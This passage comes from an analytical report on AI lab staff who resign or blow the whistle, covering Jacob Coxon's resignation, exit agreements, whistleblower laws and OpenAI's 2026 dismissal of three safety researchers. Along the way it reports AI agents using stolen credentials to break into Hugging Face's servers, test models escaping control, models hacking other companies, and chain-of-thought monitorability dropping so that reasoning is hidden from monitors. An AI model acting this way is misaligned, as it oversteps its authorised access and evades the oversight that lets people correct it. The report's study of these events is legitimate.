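He did disclose that people at the labs spoke differently in public and in private. He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, while he heard "the same people express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Outsiders could not have checked this if his colleagues had stayed silent.

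Several of them confirmed it within about two days. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

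Their agreement is strong evidence of what people at Anthropic believe but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, since they share an employer, a field and many of the same arguments. The belief is also not new. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

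Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company then said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, and pointed to its testing and its policy on when to slow development. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and warning that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

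The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares the two men's proposals and finds that they agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Paddo considers Amodei's agreement a way of keeping control of the technology while appearing to concede the point. That is a little harsh, because regulators and rivals can later quote a chief executive's call for a slowdown back at him. But paddo is right that Amodei's reply left Coxon's main demand unanswered.

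On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council that it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sent representatives, after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the representatives said they were focused on safety and open to some of the council's suggestions. Coxon's resignation had therefore put him and his former employer in front of a public body that could question them both, which a post on X can't do.

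### Whether to leave or stay

People who leave can speak more freely, stop contributing to work they think is wrong, and deprive the lab of their skills. The argument for staying is that an employee can influence decisions and see problems that outsiders can't, and that a replacement might care less. Marks, in a post preserved by The Code, said he did safety research at Anthropic because he hoped it would reduce the chance of extinction.

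Coxon's description of Anthropic exposes a weakness in the argument for staying. Anthropic justifies building dangerous technology by arguing that its rivals would be less careful, and an employee can justify staying by arguing the same about a replacement. Both the company and the employee can excuse more when the alternative looks worse. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pushing ahead. An employee who stays can guard against this by listing in advance what would make them resign and showing the list to someone outside their team.

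The departures from OpenAI in 2024 support both sides. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike resigned in May, soon after Sutskever, and Lawfare reports that the team dissolved almost at once. By August, according to Fortune (2025), Kokotajlo was saying that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. OpenAI lost people who cared about the problem. But Leike said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power even while he was there, so staying had not achieved much either. He soon joined Anthropic, so his expertise stayed in the field.

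Kokotajlo's departure produced the clearest change in a company's policy, although press coverage was responsible for much of it. His refusal to sign showed what the agreement could cost departing staff, and OpenAI abandoned the terms within about a week of Piper's first report. Dropping them was a small, specific demand that the company could meet without giving up much. Hitzig and Kalinowski resigned over decisions worth a lot of money or political goodwill, and neither resignation appears to have reversed the decision.

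Coxon's resignation had the largest public effect. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's. Within days Altman and Elon Musk had joined Amodei in saying that AI development needed to slow down. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post led three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to back one bill.

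It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. The labs had disclosed in the summer that their models had hacked other companies, more than 1,000 staff had signed the July petition, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that public opinion had turned against data centres since February. It also describes "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. These cascades can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

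The response also involved little action. By the time Coxon testified, President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and signed an agreement with the companies that contained only voluntary steps. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's post included no advice on what the public should do.

Still, the public was readier to listen to Coxon than it had been to Sharma seven months earlier, and this time senior people who had stayed at Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks, said he was telling the truth. Coxon could speak without caring about his position there, and their standing gave weight to their confirmation. His resignation would probably have mattered much less if everyone who agreed with him had already left.

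Staff who stay and object have had mixed results. Alex Turner spent months trying to change Google's Pentagon deal from inside before he resigned from DeepMind. At OpenAI, the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister lost her job after objecting to plans for erotic content in ChatGPT, although OpenAI said the two were unrelated. But staff who prevent a bad decision can rarely say so in public, so staying looks less effective than it is.

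A credible threat to leave can give staff power over a lab's leadership. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He came back and most of the old board left, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. But nobody has yet organised a threat on that scale to slow a lab down.

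Whether to resign also depends on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to the race he objected to. When Sharma and Robinson left, Anthropic and OpenAI lost people who worked on safety. A safety researcher who thinks their lab is reckless therefore has a better reason to stay than a pretraining researcher with the same opinion, at least while the lab still acts on the safety researcher's findings.

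### What the lab controls

A lab decides much of what employees lose by resigning, and it can start to reduce those losses by changing its exit agreements. A clause that protects trade secrets is reasonable, but one that forbids criticism mainly protects the company's reputation. Applicants should see the exit terms before they accept a job, because a departing employee with seven days to sign and most of their wealth at stake is in no position to negotiate.

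Vesting dates affect when people leave. Under Anthropic's six-month rule, Coxon could have waited two more months and been paid for it. A lab that doesn't want unhappy employees to linger could let equity vest monthly from the start. Waiving the rule only for people who leave on grounds of conscience would be a mistake, because it would reward employees for presenting an ordinary departure as a moral one. A more generous rule would also make critics a little less persuasive, since people believed Coxon partly because of his loss.

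Control over share sales can silence people as effectively as the power to cancel their shares. A private lab should let former staff sell on the same terms as current staff and put that promise in the contract. The problem shrinks once a lab's shares trade on a stock exchange, because former staff can then sell without the lab's permission after any lock-up period ends.

References matter in a field where a few companies do much of the hiring. In 1997 the US Supreme Court allowed a former Shell employee to sue over a bad reference that he said was retaliation for a discrimination complaint. British employers who give a reference must take reasonable care that it is accurate. Neither rule requires an employer to give a favourable reference. A lab could use the same factual format for everyone who leaves, with dates, title and duties, and forbid managers to add warnings in private phone calls.

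The lab also chooses how it replies in public. OpenAI's second statement about Kalinowski corrected her job title but did not address her complaint that the company had decided too quickly. Even if every detail was accurate, colleagues with similar doubts could easily conclude that OpenAI would belittle them too. In a better reply, the company would say which of the person's factual claims it accepts, which it disputes and what, if anything, it will change. It would also leave current staff free to say whether they agree, as Hubinger and Marks did.

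## Whistleblower laws for AI staff

Unless a statute forbids it, a lab can dismiss an employee for reporting a danger, even if its contracts contain no gag clauses. The "Right to Warn" letter objects that most whistleblower statutes focus on illegal conduct, while much of what worries lab staff is legal.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap in protection with the escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026. It is unclear whether any federal statute would have protected an employee who saw the risk in advance and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of danger, but only from government employees. The laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as defrauding shareholders.

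Labs that sell to the government are a partial exception. Federal law protects contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress, an inspector general or certain managers. That could help employees of the labs with Pentagon agreements, though a court might require the danger to be connected in some way to the contract.

At the start of December 2026, the main laws and proposals stood as follows.

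| Law | Status | Does it protect a report of a lawful danger? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | No, only suspected violations of law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force in its present form since January 2022 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | It has no whistleblower rules of its own |
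| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Mostly no, but the AI Act makes some dangers unlawful |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | In force since July 1999 | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered |

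### Whom SB 53 covers and what they may report

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The new whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model escaping control and killing or injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would almost certainly qualify. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining there, probably would not have. The definition also excludes contractors.

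A covered employee can make two kinds of report. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The Act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

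- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers what many safety researchers fear fairly well, but it leaves out harm that builds up gradually. Zoë Hitzig's worry that advertising would lead OpenAI to exploit what its users confide would not count. The Act also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which rules out many objections to military use.

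The second kind of report covers breaches of SB 53's transparency rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports a breach of these rules doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger. When an employee could make either kind of report, this one will usually be easier to defend, because it is simpler to show that a lab skipped a promised test than that skipping it could kill 50 people.

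In either case the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not remove the protection.

### Where SB 53 reports can go

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or to the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the labs' incident reports and must let the public submit them too. An employee reporting to the state therefore needs to write to the Attorney General to get SB 53's protection.

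A lab may not enforce any policy or contract that prevents these reports. It must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but anyone accused of wrongdoing does not receive the material about themselves. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a lab could comply for a long time by sending monthly notes that it is still investigating.

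If the lab retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees. A judge can also order the lab to stop while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to do so. The order stays in force during an appeal. Such orders matter a lot in AI, because a court win two years after a researcher loses access to a model comes too late to be of much use. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to breaches of its transparency rules, not to retaliation.

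Nobody can yet say how many people have used the law. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports each year, starting in 2027.

### The dispute over late amendments

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's AI bill narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The bill changed substantially on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed it. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), describes the outcome as "enhanced whistleblower protections".

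Both descriptions are partly right. SB 53 gave safety staff new protection for reporting a lawful danger, but it did not give this to most of their colleagues. It states that employees outside its definition keep their rights under section 1102.5, which lets any California employee report a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. A pretraining engineer is therefore protected when reporting that the lab has misled the state about a test, but may have no protection when reporting that the lab is lawfully doing something extremely dangerous.

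The narrow definition also gives labs some power over who is protected, because they write the job descriptions. A lab could avoid this problem by treating all its technical staff as covered.

### The federal bill and its rivals

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties, would protect many more people. It covers current and former employees and contractors in any job. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager.

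A worker who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration. The bill allows up to six years to go to court, but it takes its Labor Department procedure from an aviation safety law with a 90-day deadline. An employee who read only the bill could easily miss that deadline.

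The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the phrase would require an employee to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and would let a lab defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The bill reduces this problem by requiring only a reasonable belief that such a failure occurred, but deleting the phrase would still be better, since a junior researcher often cannot see what executives are doing about a danger.

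Gitau and colleagues identify several other gaps that are particularly serious at AI labs:

- The bill does not cover reports that a lab has broken state law, and most frontier-safety law is state law.
- Researchers at independent testing organisations may have no protection from the lab whose model they test.
- It is unclear whether an employee could recover lost equity, which may be worth far more than double back pay.
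- Nothing protects a foreign employee's immigration status, so losing the job could still mean leaving the country.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

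A rival House draft would have given staff less protection. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft's whistleblower section covers only violations of federal law, and that the draft could override the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois for three years. If the override had included SB 53's employment rules, safety staff in California could have lost their right to report dangers that break no law, and received nothing equivalent. In July one of the draft's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, put forward a separate bill also aimed at those state laws. Her office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower section.

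That threat to state law has receded. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier AI bills in early December in *The strongest AI bills yet*, including a revised version of Trahan's, and none would override stronger state laws. A broader bill from Representative Ted Lieu would protect people who report AI safety risks and does not address overriding state law, according to CNBC's *AI bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*.

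### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's RAISE Act imposes safety duties on frontier developers, but staff there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Section 740 protects any employee, former employee or individual contractor who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The law has no threshold of 50 victims and also covers people who don't work on safety, so a pretraining engineer in a lab's New York office may have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

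The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also go straight to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

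The EU's whistleblower directive mainly covers breaches of law, but it also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a researcher in Munich who reports that a lab has left such a risk largely unaddressed is reporting a possible breach. In California, the same facts might describe a danger that breaks no law.

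Unlike SB 53, European law also protects some disclosures to the press. An employee may go public if an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

Britain is outside the directive but has protected reports of dangers that break no law for longer than any of the others. Its law protects workers who report such a danger if they reasonably believe that "the health or safety of any individual" has been, is being or is likely to be endangered, anywhere in the world, and that the report is in the public interest. A contract term is void as far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. This applies to the lifetime non-disparagement clause that Sofia Liguori publicised at DeepMind.

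The Employment Appeal Tribunal has read "likely" as more probable than not, which could be a problem for people who fear catastrophe. A DeepMind researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% might fail that test, but could still report that a particular model is likely to help someone hurt people. Disclosures to the press also have to meet stricter conditions than reports to an employer or a regulator.

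### How an employee proves retaliation

Employers rarely admit to punishing a whistleblower. They usually cite a reorganisation, poor performance or a broken rule, and the stated reason is often partly true. Whether the employee wins can then depend on how much the law requires the whistleblowing to have influenced the employer's decision.

SB 53 and the federal bill both use the "contributing factor" test. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action against them, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had never reported anything.

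The California Supreme Court applied this test to the state's general whistleblower law in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG through Lowe's stores. He said his manager had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong tint, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor sales. A federal judge ruled against Lawson because he had not shown that this explanation was a pretext. The California court held that he did not need to show this, since an employer can have a genuine reason and an unlawful one at the same time.

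In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court removed another obstacle by ruling unanimously that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report shareholder fraud, don't have to prove retaliatory intent. An employee therefore doesn't have to show that a manager felt hostile or vindictive. Trevor Murray, a bond analyst, had told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant research that the law required to be independent, and UBS soon dismissed him. He won a jury verdict, but an appeals court threw it out, saying he had to prove retaliatory intent. Murray still has not clearly won. In February 2025, after the Supreme Court's ruling, the appeals court threw out the verdict again because the trial judge had told jurors that Murray's report was a contributing factor in his dismissal if it tended to affect the decision in any way.

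Suppose a tester tells the Attorney General in March that her lab skipped a biological-weapons test required by its published framework. In May the lab lays her off with other staff, and an email shows that her manager chose her partly because she had "made trouble with the state". The email is enough for the first stage, even if the budget cuts were real. The lab might respond with a February ranking that already placed her near the bottom, and show that it also laid off everyone else with her score. She would still win if this convinced the judge only that the lab would *probably* have laid her off anyway, because the lab has to prove that by clear and convincing evidence.

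The example depends on the manager knowing about the report. An anonymous report makes retaliation less likely, but if the manager correctly guesses who made it, the employee has to prove that the manager knew or suspected. Staff who report anonymously should keep dated private notes of any change in how colleagues treat them, without copying confidential files.

The test also doesn't excuse other misconduct. If the tester had also posted the lab's biological test results on X, the lab could argue that it would have dismissed anyone who did that. A similar argument would probably be central to any claim by the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026.

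European law makes it easier for employees to prove retaliation. Once they show they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must justify what it did. British law is stricter about dismissal, where the disclosure must have been the only or main reason. For lesser harms, such as a denied promotion, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer.

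### Refusing is different from reporting

Whistleblower laws protect speaking out much more than refusing work. A tester who reports a dangerous training run and keeps working on it usually has a stronger legal position than a colleague who silently declines to take part. This is hard on people who are troubled by their own part in the work. There are a few exceptions, one of which is more useful to AI staff than it first appears.

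Section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. Because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, a lab that violates its framework now also violates a statute. If the framework says the lab will not release a model before a certain test, an engineer told to help release it without the test can refuse. However, a California appeals court held in 2019 that this protection applies only if the activity is actually unlawful, so she should be sure of her facts. An employee who only reports an activity needs just a reasonable belief that it is unlawful.

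The strength of this right therefore depends on what each lab has promised. A vague framework gives staff few grounds for refusing work, and a lab can amend a strict framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's Section 740 goes further. It also protects an employee who objects to or refuses to participate in a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the practice is legal. This is probably the closest American law comes to protecting someone who refuses to work on a dangerous model. A general fear of advanced AI probably wouldn't meet the requirement that the danger be specific, but the law might protect an employee who refused to connect a model to the internet after it had repeatedly escaped its test environment.

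Federal safety law protects refusals in emergencies. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it and died less than two weeks earlier. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably believe it exposes them to death or serious injury. They must also have no reasonable alternative and no time to get the danger corrected through normal channels. An engineer who thinks AI may kill everyone in ten years cannot use this rule, because the danger is not imminent and is no greater at the engineer's workplace than anywhere else.

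British law is broader because it covers an employee who takes appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from what the employee reasonably believes is a serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" included the public. A DeepMind engineer who refused to restart a model that was attacking outside computers could make a similar argument. But the danger must be imminent, which would exclude nearly all objections to training future models.

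The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, does not protect refusals. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover employees who refuse orders they reasonably believe are unlawful. A separate bill, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, would protect government contractors' staff who refuse such orders, according to congress.wiki.

Employees who refuse should put their reasons in writing to their manager. If they say the task would break the law or create a danger the law recognises, the message may count as a protected report, even if the refusal itself is not protected. The lab could still try to show that it dismissed them only for not doing the work.

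### Reports about a model's welfare

None of these laws protects staff merely for reporting that a lab is mistreating a model. SB 53 counts deaths and injuries to people, New York's law refers to *public* health and safety, and a British tribunal would almost certainly read "any individual" as a human being. The breaches covered by European law include breaches of some animal welfare rules, but those rules don't apply to models.

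Someone reporting concerns about a model's welfare would also need a reason that the law does recognise, most plausibly safety. If a tester found that a model that seemed distressed had started deceiving its monitors outside a test, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely, she could report a critical safety incident under SB 53. She should describe the deception first, because her legal protection would depend on it and not on her belief that the model was suffering.

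An employee might also be protected if the lab has misled people. If a lab promised to keep its retired models' weights, as Anthropic has, and then secretly deleted them, an employee in California might reasonably suspect that it had deceived its customers. Section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected consumer fraud. This argument is fairly weak, since few customers choose a chatbot because of what happens to it after retirement. A false statement to investors could matter more, but only if a reasonable investor would have cared about it.

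Without such a link, the employee has to rely on the lab's own promises. Laws on religion and belief might get her different duties, but they would not stop the lab from punishing her for sending test transcripts to a regulator.

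## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on the safety of its models. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. California's new whistleblower rules probably covered all three, but may not have covered the conversations that Korbak and Balesni say led to their dismissal.

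### What the three researchers worked on

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. Researchers call the reliability of this check "monitorability". It can fall when a new design lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues say they started a cross-industry paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI. Korbak then helped find out why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra-class models. Balesni worked on commitments between companies to preserve it. Wang co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

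Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to look for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

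When members of Congress asked about the breach, OpenAI cited the METR and Redwood assessments in its response, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office. So at least some of Korbak's contact with outsiders was work that OpenAI wanted done.

### From a suspected leak to the dismissals

On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, OpenAI's new model, whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source. Later that month, the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging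 app.

OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It reportedly found that their chats with him used disappearing messages (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). Free Press Journal says only some of the three had been messaging him.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) says the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the departures the same day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Free Press Journal dates the dismissals themselves to 1 October. The researchers' letter of 8 October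 says OpenAI fired them "last week", which fits that date and rules out nearly all of September.

Korbak said he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

The three researchers' letter, addressed to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, urged the company to keep its promise to give outside auditors access, to preserve monitorability, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It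 called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Huo quotes an unnamed research leader's internal memo, which OpenAI says it sent to staff the day before the letter appeared: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. OpenAI was not legally required to reply, and it does not appear to have published a reply by early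 December. There was also no sign by then that the researchers had sued, that a regulator had acted or that OpenAI had issued new rules on outside contact.

### What OpenAI reportedly alleged and how the researchers answered

OpenAI has not published a specific charge against any of the three. The allegations in the table come from press accounts of the investigation, from what the researchers say the company told them, and from rumours they chose to answer.

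| Reported allegation | The researchers' answer | What neither side has published |
|---|---|---|
| One or more of them leaked Astra's design to The Information | None of them was the source, and the article undermined their own work | Evidence of who the source was |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing | The messages in question and the rules in force when he sent them |
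| Balesni spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything | What he shared and any written approval for it |
| They gave Greenblatt details of model designs | They shared no confidential information outside the company | What the Signal chats said |
| Wang accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | Her requests to IT and the access records |
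| One or more of them shared a board-level memo | OpenAI never raised this with them | The memo and evidence of who shared it |

OpenAI's general statements are hard to compare with these answers. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told Huo that all three had violated policies more than once and, in Huo's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. The statement to Huo suggests that contact with the evaluators was at least part of the complaint, which fits Korbak's account better.

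Both sides could be telling the truth about Balesni. He may have removed everything he thought was sensitive, while OpenAI may have thought that what remained was still secret, or that the decision wasn't his to make. The letter is also carefully worded, saying that the three do not *believe* they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and it does not mention Signal or the phones.

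The most useful document would be OpenAI's policy on outside contact as it stood in August and September. The company says its policies are clear, but according to the letter, people were developing them "in real time" during the investigation. OpenAI could probably settle that disagreement by releasing the policy, without revealing anything about how its models work.

### OpenAI's security interest

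OpenAI had good reasons to take a suspected leak seriously. A rival or a foreign government could save a great deal of time and money by learning how Astra works. Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. That accusation has nothing to do with the three researchers, but it helps explain why a security team might have been unwilling to rely on good intentions. Even a trustworthy outside researcher may have a hacked phone.

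Disappearing messages make this problem worse because the company can't find out what staff have told outsiders. Many people use them out of habit or for privacy, so using them is weak evidence of hiding something. Still, a lab can reasonably tell staff with access to its most valuable secrets to discuss work only in channels it can check.

OpenAI's public silence is poor evidence that the charges are false, because it cannot describe a leaked design without spreading it further, and companies often avoid publishing accusations against former employees for fear of a defamation claim. But these reasons do not explain why it would withhold the details from the people it accused, who already knew about the work. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details about what he had said or done, and nothing in writing.

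Critics accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy. On 12 September Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, complains that two days after the signing OpenAI dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators.

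This comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a company can consistently welcome auditors who work under an agreement and forbid its staff to talk privately with them. A lab that cannot trust its staff to keep to the agreed channels has a reason to give auditors less access. The criticism is much stronger in Korbak's case if, as he says, OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, because the company had made him METR's technical contact.

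### Whether advocacy caused the dismissals

A newspaper article about a secret design reportedly prompted the investigation. The article would have worried OpenAI whatever its safety staff had been saying, so the order of events does not show that the company dismissed the three researchers for their advocacy.

Their opinions were also fairly common at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards AI systems that people cannot monitor. He and several hundred colleagues had signed the petition that used Wang's term. OpenAI did not dismiss everyone who held these opinions, but it could still have punished the people who argued for them most forcefully.

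Their advocacy may have made them suspects. According to Free Press Journal, the Journal described the three as having campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. When an article appeared about a design that did the opposite, a security team would naturally have looked at the people known to oppose such designs and to talk to outsiders. It may then have found a real breach of the rules. In that case, OpenAI could truthfully say that it dismissed them for mishandling information, even though it would never have looked at their phones if they had kept quiet.

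Evidence of how OpenAI treated other staff would help to test this. If the security team asked everyone who knew about Astra's design to unlock their phones, the three have less reason to think it singled them out. If it asked only the people who had argued for monitorability, it needs to explain why it suspected only them. OpenAI's account would also be more convincing if it had dismissed people who shared similar material but had no history of advocacy.

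### How whistleblower law would apply

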